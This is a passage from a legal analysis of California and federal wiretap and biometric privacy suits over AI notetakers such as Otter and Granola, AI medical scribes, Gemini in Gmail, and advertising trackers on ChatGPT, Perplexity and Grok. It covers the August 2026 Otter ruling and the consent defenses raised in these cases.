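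Otter disclosed the training only in its privacy policy. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Otter gets "explicit permission" for training when users tick a box, but the longer passage that Brewer quoted mentions the box only for manual review of particular recordings. Otter stated separately that it trains on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts that may contain personal information, and it mentioned no box for either. Brewer had not accepted any policy. Otter asked its account holders to "make sure" they had permission from coworkers and friends, but that request does not establish that those people consented.

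In the complaint, Brewer also argued that Otter must have learned what people said in order to remove identifying details from it. This argument seems weak because software could strip out names mechanically, hours after the meeting, and Judge Breyer held in *Torres* that neither mechanical processing nor later reading violates the clause. The live transcript is much better evidence that Otter's software read the conversation as it happened.

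The combined complaint also alleged that Otter takes screenshots and makes voiceprints, which it uses to recognize the same speaker in different meetings. In March 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that Otter had repeatedly recorded job interviews and medical consultations, even after participants tried to disable it, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026). Otter would find it very hard to argue that someone who tried to turn the bot off had consented to being recorded.

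Otter's main defense was that it is not a third party, because it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026). It also argued that nobody had suffered a concrete injury. The first argument has some appeal, since an account holder could lawfully type notes during the meeting, and Otter's software does the same job faster.

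### The ruling of August 2026

Judge Eumi Lee heard the parties on August 3, 2026, and said she was "not persuaded" that the plaintiffs lacked standing, as Miller (2026), in *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*, reported. She ruled ten days later. According to O'Connell, who runs a consultancy for wealth managers and gives the fullest account of the order, these claims survived:

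- the claim under the federal Wiretap Act;
- the core CIPA claim, for every California plaintiff;
- the claims under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, for capturing voiceprints;
- a claim for invasion of privacy by one plaintiff, who described a call with a medical provider.

Lee dismissed the other plaintiffs' claims for invasion of privacy. She also dismissed the claims under federal and California computer-hacking laws because the plaintiffs had not alleged the kind of loss those laws require. She let the plaintiffs amend most of the dismissed claims.

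Lee assumed that the facts in the complaint were true and did not find that Otter had eavesdropped on anyone. Otter can still contest everything the plaintiffs say about its software. Some summaries suggest otherwise. Clifford Chance wrote that a court had "found" that a notetaker acted as a third-party eavesdropper. O'Connell told wealth managers that the court had held that all-party consent laws "reach its customers too", although the plaintiffs had sued Otter, not its customers. He adds that the order is not a verdict. Baird Holm accurately describes the ruling as a decision about what the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged.

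### Why training mattered

Lee rejected Otter's main defense because the plaintiffs alleged that Otter kept their conversations and used them to develop its own machine-learning models. Those allegations made it plausible that Otter was itself an eavesdropper and not just an extension of the person who invited it.

The allegation describes actual use, so it should satisfy both the extension test and the capability test, and the ruling therefore does little to settle which test is correct. Otter might respond that better speech recognition gives the account holder more accurate notes, but it benefits every other customer too, and the account holder did not need Otter to train a model on Brewer's words to get notes of one meeting.

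A notetaker vendor that never trained on its customers' meetings would have a good defense under the extension test, since it would only be producing notes for the person who asked for them. It could still lose under the capability test if it stored readable transcripts it could use. Bloomberg Government notes that a vendor with a right to mine meeting data can expose the company that hired it to liability for the vendor's violations. An employer that buys a notetaker therefore has its own reason to read the terms on training.

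The Illinois claims avoid this dispute because they don't depend on whether Otter was a party to the meeting or whose tool it was. Illinois's biometric law lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers, as Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* explains, and a company that collects them needs the speaker's written release. Jasper and Michael Walker sued Otter under this law in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025), and Fireflies faces similar suits. These claims apply only if the notetaker collects voiceprints. Granola may not need them, because it can label speakers with the display names that the meeting platform supplies or guess from context who is talking. The plaintiff suing Granola has not brought a biometric claim.

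### Private enough to sue, but not always confidential

Lee held that the plaintiffs had standing because they plausibly alleged that they were injured when their private conversations were recorded, transcribed and retained without consent, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The plaintiff in *Popa v. Microsoft*, who had only browsed a pet shop's website, had no such injury.

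Yet Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several of the same plaintiffs failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy. They had called their meetings "private" or "sensitive" without saying what the meetings were about. Clifford Chance describes Lee's requirement as one for alleging a "confidential communication", the term in section 632. Section 631 has no such requirement, which helps explain why the core CIPA claim survived for everyone in California while other privacy claims did not.

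The two conclusions can be reconciled. To have standing, a plaintiff needs a kind of harm that courts recognize. A claim about a confidential conversation also needs facts showing that the conversation was confidential, and calling it "sensitive" only states a conclusion. Many work meetings are not confidential in the legal sense, because everyone expects somebody to take minutes or record them for absent colleagues.

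The requirement is still somewhat uncomfortable for plaintiffs, who must describe a conversation they wanted to keep private in a public court filing. In the Siri case, Judge White let people proceed without revealing what they had said, because it was enough that they were in a bedroom. Being on a Zoom call is much weaker evidence that a conversation was private. The plaintiff who mentioned a medical provider succeeded because that detail showed why the call was private without disclosing the illness. The others could probably fix their claims by adding similar details, such as that a meeting was a job interview or that the host had limited who could attend.

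### Chamberlain v. Granola

On July 30, 2026, two weeks before Lee's ruling, Tarra Chamberlain of Florida sued Granola in the same court. She had never used the product or accepted its terms. She alleges that another participant's copy of Granola captured her meetings, and she seeks to represent a nationwide class and a California subclass. Her claims include violations of the Wiretap Act, sections 631 and 632 of CIPA, and California's computer-access law.

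Much of her complaint concerns default settings. Granola uses anonymized meeting data from its Free and Business plans to improve its models unless the user opts out. An employer on the Business plan cannot opt out for the whole office, so each user has to find the setting. Opting out affects only future meetings. Granola acknowledges that it cannot guarantee it didn't use earlier data, and that nobody can remove particular material from a model trained on it. People like Chamberlain don't have accounts, so they cannot change the setting.

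Lee's reasoning helps Chamberlain, because she also alleges that the vendor trains on the conversations it captures. The day before the ruling, Barnes & Thornburg predicted that a loss for Otter would be a very bad sign for Granola, because Otter, unlike Granola, sends a bot that people can see. Granola would have a hard time arguing that people accepted its presence by continuing to talk, because it advertised that they would not know about it.

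But the invisibility also causes problems for the plaintiff, because people who never saw a notetaker will struggle to say which of their meetings it captured. Saladrigas and colleagues describe Chamberlain as alleging that Granola intercepted her "Microsoft Teams and/or Zoom communications", which is vague. If her judge follows Lee, she will have to describe at least one conversation in enough detail to show that it was confidential.

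Granola's defaults may also make it harder to certify a class. Suppose three colleagues each record a meeting with Granola, one on the Free plan, one on the Business plan after opting out of training, and one on a plan that does not train by default. Under the extension test, Granola would probably be a third party to the first meeting and only a tool in the other two, and the people being recorded would not know which applied to them. Under the capability test, Granola's role might be the same in all three meetings, so the choice of test could decide whether the case can proceed as a class action.

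Chamberlain also has to explain why California law protects someone in Florida. In *Busby*, a Pennsylvania resident could sue under CIPA because the vendor plausibly recorded and analyzed calls in California. Granola has an office in San Francisco, but a British company develops its software, so the parties may dispute where the interception happened. As of October 22, 2026, Bleicher and Landis reported no ruling in the case.

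### Can the recording supply its own wrongful purpose?

The federal claims against Otter and Granola face the same obstacle. In each meeting, a participant had turned on the notetaker, which is normally all the consent federal law requires. The plaintiffs therefore need the crime-tort exception, which requires them to show that the vendor had a wrongful purpose. They have alleged two such purposes, which deserve different answers.

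Chamberlain asserts that Granola cannot rely on its customer's consent because Granola violated CIPA and other laws. Her theory is that recording her without everyone's agreement is itself the crime, and that Granola recorded her in order to commit it.

The Ninth Circuit's case law is against Chamberlain. *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999) concerned a television reporter who secretly recorded her coworkers at a telephone psychic business. The court held that the purpose of the interception matters, not whether the interception itself broke another law. Barnes & Thornburg call this a significant hurdle for Chamberlain because the torts she alleges "are essentially the recording". Bleicher and Landis also say the exception requires an independent criminal or tortious act. This requirement is sensible, since Congress's one-party consent rule would otherwise mean little in California.

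Brewer alleged that Otter's wrongful purpose in recording people was to use their words for training after the meeting, without permission and for its own profit. Lee found this theory plausible, according to O'Connell, so plaintiffs now also have a ruling in their favor, though it does not bind the judge in Chamberlain's case.

The training theory fits *Sussman* much better. Training happens after the recording, and Otter could make notes without it, so training is a separate act from recording. Otter's privacy policy stated that it trains on recordings, which suggests that it already intended to do so when each meeting began. The timing matters because the exception depends on why someone intercepted a conversation, and a company that decided to train on its recordings only a year later would not have made them for that purpose.

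The difficulty is that the training must itself be a crime or a tort. Brewer suggested several candidates:

- Conversion, which means taking someone else's property. It is doubtful that people own the sentences they speak in a meeting in the way they own a laptop.
- Unauthorized access to a computer. Lee dismissed those claims for lack of a suitable loss. That does not by itself mean that no crime occurred, because the loss requirement in the federal statute limits who may sue. But the audio reached Otter through a meeting platform that had admitted its bot, which does not look much like breaking into Brewer's computer.
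- Intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of invading someone's private affairs. Listening completes this tort, so it runs into the same problem as Chamberlain's theory.

CIPA's own use clause may be a better candidate, because it would make training on an unlawfully captured meeting a second, later offense. A judge could accept that offense as independent of the recording. A stricter judge could answer that the use is wrongful only because the recording was, so the two are a single wrong. The stricter answer seems closer to the spirit of *Sussman*, though the use clause does describe a different act from the recording.

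Otter and Granola can also argue that their purpose was to build a better product, not to commit a tort. Website operators have made the same argument about advertising. It cannot be right in its broadest form, because it would also excuse a blackmailer, who wants money and not the crime itself. A more persuasive, narrower version is that the law should at least require a company to have intended the act that makes its conduct wrongful. Otter plainly intended to train on recordings, so the remaining question is whether the training was unlawful.

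In the Ninth Circuit, therefore, a recording that violates CIPA should not defeat one participant's consent for that reason alone. Later training might defeat it, if the plaintiffs can identify a law that the training itself breaks. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* treats these suits as a first test of whether wiretapping claims against notetakers are viable. The federal claim is the weakest part of the suits, and if it fails, Californians can still sue under CIPA, but people in other states have more to lose. Barnes & Thornburg expect that Chamberlain would then have a considerably harder time winning certification of a nationwide class.

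### Recording in the examination room

Doctors have begun to use AI that records a visit and drafts the medical notes. Lawyers often call it "ambient" AI because it runs in the background while the doctor and patient talk. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* describes a CIPA complaint in the Northern District of California over AI transcription in a medical setting. Two other suits, *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare* and *Stewart v. Kurien*, concern the recording of medical visits.

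If other judges follow Judge Freeman's ruling in the Google Assistant case, section 631 will not cover an in-person medical visit. Section 632 does cover it, and binds participants as well as outsiders, so a patient can sue the clinic for recording the visit without showing that the software company is a third party. The extension and capability tests therefore matter much less than they do for Brewer's claim. If the visit takes place by video, the patient can also try section 631, and a judge would then have to decide whether the software company was a third party or an extension of the clinic.

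Patients should also find it easier to show that the conversation was confidential. In the Otter case, the mention of a medical provider was enough to save one plaintiff's claim for invasion of privacy. Section 632 forbids secretly recording a confidential conversation, but the law has always let people take notes of one. A patient who sees the doctor typing has no reason to think that a microphone is also on, so a clinic would have a weak defense if it argued that recording is only a more accurate way of taking the notes patients expect.

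Most of these cases are therefore likely to depend on consent. The plaintiff in *Saucedo* alleges that the AI's notes falsely stated that the patient had agreed to the recording. Such an error could occur without malice, because software that drafts notes can insert a standard sentence about consent into every record, whether or not anyone asked the patient, and a busy doctor may approve the note without noticing.

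If the allegation is true, it undermines the evidence a clinic would normally rely on. A doctor's note that a patient consented usually carries weight because the doctor was there and wrote it at the time. A sentence that software adds automatically shows only how someone configured the software. It could even help the patient, because it suggests that whoever wrote it knew the law required consent.

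If the clinic or its vendor still has the audio, it could show whether the patient consented, but only if the doctor asked after the recording began. In that case, the recording had already run without permission, perhaps for a few seconds. If the doctor asked beforehand, the recording might not include the question, even if the patient said yes. A clinic that deletes its audio quickly to protect patients' privacy also deletes any evidence of consent it contained.

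A consent sentence inserted automatically into patients' records would give each side an argument in a class action. If the same words appear in thousands of records, the plaintiffs can use them as common evidence that the records prove nothing about consent. But some doctors will have asked their patients anyway, so the clinic can argue that the court must find out what each doctor said to each patient. Individual questions of this kind have defeated other privacy class actions.

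## 2025 to 2026: AI inside email and suits against chatbot companies

Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI, the company that runs it. That makes OpenAI a party to the conversation, and a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. *Court Grants Dismissal of Wiretapping and Contract Claims* (Inside Class Actions, 2022) reports that a California judge in *Rodriguez v. Google*, a suit over data that Google collected from other companies' apps, repeated that section 631 requires a third party to intercept a message during transmission.

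Under that rule, it should not matter whether OpenAI trains its models on the chats. Training counted against Otter because the people in those meetings were talking to each other, while a ChatGPT user is talking to the company that does the training. This difference is presumably one of the complications that Dinzeo has in mind in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (2026), which says the Otter ruling offers clues but also exposes complications for suits over ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Plaintiffs have to find somebody else who received their words, and in 2026 they pointed to Meta, Google and TikTok, whose advertising code allegedly ran on the chatbots' websites.

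When a plaintiff sues over AI inside an email service, the main difficulty is showing that the AI read anything. The plaintiff can try to argue that Google itself is a third party, without finding another company, because people who write emails are addressing the recipient and Google only carries the message.

### Gemini in Gmail

Thomas Thele sued Google in the Northern District of California on November 11, 2025. He alleged that in October Google had secretly turned on its AI assistant, Gemini, for everyone who used Gmail, its messaging service Chat or its video service Meet, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*. Users had previously had to opt in, but now had to find the setting and turn it off. The suit includes claims under CIPA, California's computer-access law and the federal Stored Communications Act, according to the lawyer Vivian Wen.

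Google replied that the plaintiffs had not alleged "that any specific communication of theirs was ever accessed", let alone misused. Judge Noel Wise agreed on July 7, 2026, and dismissed the case for lack of standing. The complaint listed financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" gleaned, but it did not identify any that Gemini had accessed or used. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes Wise's examples of uses of their data that the plaintiffs had not seen: "targeted advertisements, personalized suggestions, or other changes in their services".

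Wise also held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an order against Google, because they could remove any future risk by disabling the feature. This reasoning is fair for an account holder who now knows about the setting. It would not work against someone who writes to a Gmail user from another service, because that person cannot change the recipient's settings. California's all-party rule matters most to such senders, as the Yahoo case showed, but the plaintiffs in *Thele* were Google's own users.

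Wise dismissed the case on standing, so she did not have to decide whether Google was a third party, whether Gemini read messages in transit or whether users had consented. She gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on August 18 that they had filed a new complaint, which still accuses Google of presenting the feature as opt-in while turning it on by default. On October 22 Bleicher and Landis described the case as pending.

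Wen reads *Thele* as requiring plaintiffs to allege what an AI tool did, not what it could do, and suggests this principle could apply broadly. That is right about standing, but it doesn't rule out the capability test. In *Ambriz*, Google's software had allegedly transcribed the plaintiffs' calls, and the parties disputed what Google could do with them afterwards, whereas the *Thele* plaintiffs had not shown that Gemini processed any of their messages.

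### What an email plaintiff would have to show

The claims against Google depend heavily on when Gemini runs. If it analyzes every message on arrival, anyone who received private mail while the feature was on has a straightforward claim that Google's software processed it. If it runs only when a user asks for a summary, turning the feature on by default may not have affected most people's mail. The plaintiffs in the older Gmail cases avoided this problem by alleging that Google scanned all incoming messages.

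An outsider can't see Google's servers, but some evidence appears on the user's screen. If Gmail displays a summary that the user never requested, some software must have processed the email's text. A plaintiff who saved such a summary of a letter from a clinic, for example, could identify the message and show that it was private and that the AI had used it. Wise's reference to personalized suggestions implies that such evidence might have helped.

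A claim under the reading clause also requires that Google read the message in transit. A summary that appears with a newly delivered email suggests that the software processed the email around the time it arrived, though possibly just after delivery. A summary of last month's thread was almost certainly made from stored messages. In the *Matera* settlement, Google promised not to process emails for advertising before users could open them, but summarizing emails has nothing to do with advertising.

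The plaintiff would then have to answer Google's claim that it was helping its own user. Under the extension test, software that summarizes an email for its recipient looks like the recipient's tool, unless Google also uses the email for its own purposes. California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool to Track Users* quotes a company statement that Google does not train the models behind Gemini on data from Gmail and its other workplace services "without permission". If that is accurate, plaintiffs cannot easily make the allegation that hurt Otter. They could still question what Google counts as permission, especially if that includes leaving a default setting unchanged.

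Advertising may give plaintiffs a stronger argument. TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026) reports that Google changed its privacy policy on October 16, 2026. The change concerns Personal Intelligence, which lets people share their Gmail, Drive and Photos content with other Google services. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026) explains that Google does not use this content for targeted advertising by default, but may use what people share through the feature to personalize advertisements. A user who shared their email this way after reading the policy would struggle to deny consent. A friend whose emails are in that user's mailbox did not agree to any of this, and could argue that Google was using the emails for its own purposes. But the friend would still have to show that Google read the emails in transit rather than from the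 mailbox.

### Perplexity and the private mode

On March 31, 2026, a man suing as John Doe filed a complaint in San Francisco against Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and against Meta and Google. He said he had asked Perplexity for legal and financial advice without knowing that trackers on the site passed on his messages. According to the summary of the complaint in Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026), the trackers downloaded onto users' devices as soon as users logged in and gave Meta and Google full access to the conversations.

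According to *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026), Perplexity allegedly sent complete transcripts of users' messages along with their email and internet addresses, even in its "Incognito" mode, which the complaint called a "sham". In that mode, Perplexity told users that their threads would not be saved to their history and would expire after 24 hours. This notice concerned only what Perplexity kept, so Perplexity could have said it was literally true. But most people who choose a mode called Incognito want fewer companies to see what they type, and few would guess that the notice still allowed Perplexity to share their messages with Meta.

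The plaintiff, identified in the dismissal papers as David Noel, dropped the case before any ruling. The reason isn't public, and the dismissal is not evidence of whether the claims had merit.

### How a question reaches Meta

Amargo Couture of San Diego sued OpenAI in the Southern District of California on May 13, 2026. PPC Land (2026) sets out her account of how Meta's tracking code, the Pixel, worked on ChatGPT's website:

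1. OpenAI puts the Pixel in its web page, and a visitor's browser runs it along with the rest of the page.
2. The visitor asks a question, such as who won the Super Bowl in 2005.
3. ChatGPT gives the conversation a short title, "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", which the browser displays as the name of the tab.
4. The Pixel copies the title and makes the browser send it to an address at facebook.com.
5. The browser attaches Facebook's cookies, small files that identify it. If the visitor is logged in to Facebook, one of them contains an unencrypted ID number that anybody can use to look up the person's profile.
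6. Meta adds the information to the data it uses to target advertisements.

Google Analytics allegedly received the same title, along with Google's own cookies. When someone logged in to ChatGPT with an email address, Google also received a hash of the address, which is a string of characters that a formula produces from it. Hashing offers little protection here because Google can run the addresses it already knows through the same formula and look for a match.

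Couture's complaint reproduces network traffic from April 28, 2026, that shows the Super Bowl title leaving the browser with the cookies. Plaintiffs in several earlier tracker cases had no comparable evidence. Inside Class Actions' *Court Tosses Google Pixel Wiretap Complaint* (2024) reports that a court dismissed a suit against Google in 2024 because the plaintiffs said only that healthcare providers "could configure and use" its tools to send patients' information, not that any had done so. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Meta Beat Consumer Lawsuit Over Drug-Data Collection* (2025) reports that patients of the online provider BlueChew lost in September 2025 because they gave no facts to support their claim that the company shared their data with Google and Meta.

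But Couture hasn't shown this for anything private. She says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances, but the example in her complaint is a football score. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, publicly wondered whether OpenAI has its title-writing software leave out sensitive details. If it does, a question about a tumor might be titled just "Medical question", and Couture would have a much weaker complaint.

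Couture may lack standing even if the title is revealing. In *Maghoney*, a visitor to the health website Verywell said that its owner, Dotdash, had let advertisers learn of his searches about genital warts and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Few search terms seem more sensitive, but the judge applied *Popa v. Microsoft* and dismissed the case for lack of standing, according to Inside Class Actions' *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under Popa* (2026). Couture could argue that her case differs because a Facebook ID ties the title to a named person, while the summary of Maghoney's complaint mentions his internet address and device information.

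### Are titles and addresses contents?

A title like "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" fits the federal definition of contents well, because its whole purpose is to identify the conversation's subject. It doesn't matter much that ChatGPT chose the words, since a wiretapper who passed on only a summary of a call would still have disclosed the call's meaning.

Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that an ordinary web page has a fixed title, whereas ChatGPT writes one during the conversation, probably by giving the user's first message to a language model. A chat title is therefore more revealing than a newspaper's headline, because it shows what the user wanted to know rather than what the newspaper wrote.

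The timing could also hurt Couture. ChatGPT can't write a title summarizing a question until OpenAI has received the question, so the question is no longer in transit when Meta gets the title. Bloomberg Government reported that the plaintiff in the suit against Express Scripts survived a motion to dismiss by alleging that Meta learned what he had sent before the pharmacy did. Couture can hardly make the same allegation about a title.

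The plaintiff could answer that the title is a message from OpenAI, which her browser in California was still receiving. The reading clause would then apply only if Meta read the title, or tried to, while her browser was receiving it. She alleges that Meta processes incoming data immediately, but Judges Breyer and Chhabria both treated anything a company does with a message after receiving it as too late, even when the delay is very short.

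Web addresses are harder to classify. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, filed in California on May 14, 2026, the plaintiff says that Grok gives every conversation its own address and that anyone with the address can open the full transcript. *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok* describes the claim that xAI passed these addresses to the three companies through trackers. The complaint cites *Your AI Assistant Is Leaking Your Conversations*, a report that found Google received the addresses and related page data regardless of users' cookie choices.

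An address of random characters can give access to a conversation but reveals nothing by itself. The hospital website addresses that a judge counted as contents included words like "colitis", so a reader could learn something without opening the page. If Grok's addresses contain no such words, xAI can argue that Google intercepted only data about the conversation.

Skaggs's best response is that the address gives access to everything both sides wrote, far more than a word like "colitis" reveals. That access is a good reason for alarm, but the argument fits poorly with the rule that an interception must happen in transit. A company that opens the address later gets the transcript from xAI's storage, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Konop* that reading a password-protected website with someone else's login is not an interception. Unless the trackers also sent the text or a descriptive title,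 the companies may have received no contents in transit. Google would have obtained the transcript only if a person or program there opened the address.

Plaintiffs could once fall back on section 638.51, which covers devices that record routing data. In one case over its Pixel, Meta argued that people who say the Pixel captured contents cannot also sue under that section, but the court was not persuaded, according to Mondaq's *Meta Pixel Case Survives Motion to Dismiss*. California's amendment of September 2026, however, removes private suits over routing data from websites, so whether an address counts as contents will matter more.

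Doe's complaint against Perplexity would have avoided most of these problems. Nobody could seriously dispute that complete transcripts are contents, and a tracker that copied each message as the user sent it would have acquired the words in transit. Unfortunately for the development of the law, the case ended early.

### Suing the party

The Perplexity plaintiff sued both the company that allegedly sent the data and the companies that received it. Couture sued only OpenAI, which is a party to the chats. Her section 631 claim therefore rests on the aiding clause. She alleges that OpenAI helped Meta and Google eavesdrop by installing the trackers. She will have to prove what Meta and Google did, much as the plaintiffs in the retail chat cases had to prove what the vendor did.

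Proving that Meta and Google were third parties should be easier. Couture quotes Meta's documentation for businesses, according to which the Pixel helps show their advertisements "to the right people", and she says Meta also uses the data it collects to target advertisements for other companies. If so, Meta was using the data for itself, which satisfies both the extension test and the capability test.

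The federal claim depends on the crime-tort exception because OpenAI is a party to the communications and had agreed to the trackers. Couture argues that OpenAI's purpose was to violate CIPA and invade her privacy. Her reliance on CIPA has the same flaw as the claim against Granola, because it treats the interception itself as the wrongful purpose. Disclosing private questions to an advertising company is at least a separate act from receiving them. OpenAI can still make the usual reply that its purpose was commercial, not wrongful.

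Section 632 may suit Couture better, since it doesn't require that a message be intercepted in transit, and the jury in the Flo case found Meta liable under it. But she would have to overcome the presumption that nothing typed online is confidential, and ChatGPT users know that OpenAI keeps their chats, because the website lists them. Flo's users could point to a promise of confidentiality. Couture may have something similar, because PPC Land notes that OpenAI's stated principles rule out selling conversations to advertisers. Sending a chat's title through a tracker is not obviously a sale, but a user who had read that promise might reasonably have expected Meta not to receive the title.

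### Did the users agree?

OpenAI mainly argues that Couture consented. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved to dismiss in July 2026, arguing that she accepted its privacy policy when she created an account and that it disclosed in the policy that users' prompts go to vendors and service providers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in an August 19 filing that it warns users in both its terms of use and its privacy policy that it may pass their prompts to "third parties". OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff for a hearing on October 5.

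A defense like this requires two things. The user must have agreed to the document, and the document must describe what the company did.

OpenAI's wording looks vulnerable on the second point. A vendor or service provider is normally a company that works for OpenAI, such as one that rents it servers. A user could agree to that and still be surprised that Meta received the topic of her chat, with her name attached, to sell advertising. Judge Koh took this approach in the 2013 Gmail case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *What's in Your Privacy Policy* (2013) quotes her finding that a reasonable user who read Google's policies "would not have necessarily understood" what Google was doing with her mail. The term "third parties" would cover Meta, but it would also cover every other company, which makes it a poor description of any particular recipient.

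PPC Land reports that OpenAI updated its policy on April 30, 2026, and disclosed for the first time that it shares user information with marketing partners for targeting elsewhere. Couture says the tracking took place throughout 2025 and 2026, and the traffic in her complaint dates from two days before the update. Under *Javier*, consent must come before the interception, so the new wording cannot cover earlier chats. The update may even help Couture, because it raises the question of why the old policy needed the added disclosure. OpenAI can reply that it was only spelling out what the old policy already allowed.

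xAI ran into trouble on the first point. On August 13, 2026, a California federal judge refused to send a Grok user's proposed privacy class action to Texas. xAI had relied on a clause in its terms that requires users to sue there. The judge held that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

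The ruling decided only where the case would be heard, but its reasoning should also apply to whether users consented to tracking. If the screens did not bring the terms to users' attention, xAI will find it hard to argue that users agreed to trackers by accepting those terms. It could still try to show that a particular user knew about the tracking in some other way. The ruling helps Couture less because it depended on the design of Grok's screens, and OpenAI's sign-up page may display its terms more clearly.

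The subject of a chat may also matter. Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge rejected consent as a ground for dismissing claims over Facebook's Pixel on an online pharmacy's website, to the extent that the claims concerned personal health information. A pharmacy can at least guess which pages reveal an illness and keep trackers off them, but a chatbot company cannot sort chats by page because people type recipes, tax questions and symptoms into the same box.

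Batt, who works for an organization that sues technology companies, argues that CIPA requires informed agreement and that clicking "I agree" on a generic policy may not be enough. She concedes that a company could defeat every claim in the Perplexity suit by clearly asking users first. Companies have a reason not to, since a user told that Meta will learn the topic of the chat may decide not to bring up a rash. Batt also warns that a chatbot itself might wrongly assure a user that everything typed is confidential. Courts have not yet decided whether such an assurance would outweigh the written terms, but it should at least count as evidence that the user did not knowingly consent.

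Consent will also affect whether these cases can proceed as class actions. Koh refused to certify a class in the Gmail litigation because users had seen many different disclosures. If most ChatGPT users saw the same sign-up screen and accepted the same policy, a court could decide whether nearly all of them consented at once. The outcome would depend on whether OpenAI's wording is good enough, and a loss would be very damaging to the company. Couture's proposed class is nationwide and, by her estimate, includes millions of people.

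### People who read the chats

Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI on September 16, 2026, over alleged human review of chats rather than advertising trackers. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Law360 mentions no wiretap claim.

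A wiretap claim over such reviewers would be difficult under section 631, because reviewers who open saved conversations are reading them from storage, not in transit. If they work only on OpenAI's instructions, OpenAI can also call them an extension of itself, as a company might describe a temporary worker who reads its mail. The Google Assistant and Siri plaintiffs also complained about human reviewers, but they mainly argued that the companies should never have recorded their speech, whereas ChatGPT users send their words to OpenAI on purpose.

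Users whose chats were read by a stranger may have a weaker wiretap claim than users whose four-word chat titles a program sent to Meta, because liability under section 631 depends on when someone read the message and whether that reader was an outsider. Many users would probably mind the stranger more, and Bruce Boyden's theory, which requires at least the potential for human awareness, supports that reaction. A claim that OpenAI broke its privacy promises does not depend on when the message was read or whether the reader was an outsider.

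## 2025 to 2026: California's attempt to narrow its law

A claim under section 631 of the California Penal Code requires that a tracker capture the contents of a communication, and one that collects only a web address may not do so. Section 638.51 has no such requirement. Claims under section 638.51 became the most common CIPA claims against websites, and in 2026 the legislature changed the law to stop most of those suits.

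### From dialed numbers to web visits

A pen register is a device that records the numbers someone dials but not the conversation. A trap and trace device records the numbers of incoming calls. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court held that police use of a pen register is not a search, because callers do not expect the numbers they dial to be private. Congress responded in 1986 with a statute on pen registers, and California added its own version, section 638.51, in 2015. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature wanted to guide police and courts on pen register orders and gave little thought, if any, to websites.

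The wording is much broader than that purpose. The section forbids "any person" from installing or using a pen register without a court order. A pen register can be any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". Plaintiffs argue that a browser's request for a web page is an outgoing communication, and that the visitor's IP address, which identifies a connection on the internet, is addressing information. On this theory, a tracker that sends the address to an advertising company is a pen register, and the website's owner broke the law by installing it.

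Most federal judges in California have accepted this. In *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), a data broker's code in other companies' apps secretly collected users' locations, and the court held that such software could be a "process". *Shah v. Fandom* (2024) extended the reasoning to ordinary advertising trackers on a gaming website. Fandom pointed out that visitors necessarily disclose their IP addresses to any site they open. The court answered that those visitors have not necessarily agreed to give their addresses to the companies behind the trackers. It recognized Fandom's concern that such suits could disrupt how the internet works, but said that narrowing the statute was up to the legislature.

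State trial judges have mostly disagreed with the federal courts. One wrote in *Casillas v. Transitions Optical* that the plaintiff was "merely describing what happens every time any user accesses any website". The committee called both positions reasonable but thought the federal one better, because California copied the federal statute after courts had applied it to the internet.

Jones Day explains that plaintiffs came to prefer section 638.51 because it seemed easier to satisfy than sections 631 and 632 and doesn't expressly require confidentiality. A plaintiff may be able to start a claim for $5,000 by visiting a site and noting which companies received their IP address, without typing anything or working out what a vendor did with the data.

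### How many suits there were

The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored the bill to narrow CIPA, told the committee that plaintiffs had filed about 600 suits against California businesses by early 2025 and 4,000 by the middle of 2026. *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (CalMatters, 2026) reports a similar total from lawyers for small companies, more than 4,000 claims in four years.

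Both figures come from people who wanted fewer suits. The Alliance's figure also covers CIPA suits generally, though the committee agreed that pen register claims made up most of the recent surge over website tracking. But the count leaves out demand letters, which the Alliance estimates number in the tens of thousands. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690, Narrowing Private Rights of Action Under CIPA* (2026) says the count also appears to omit many thousands of arbitrations.

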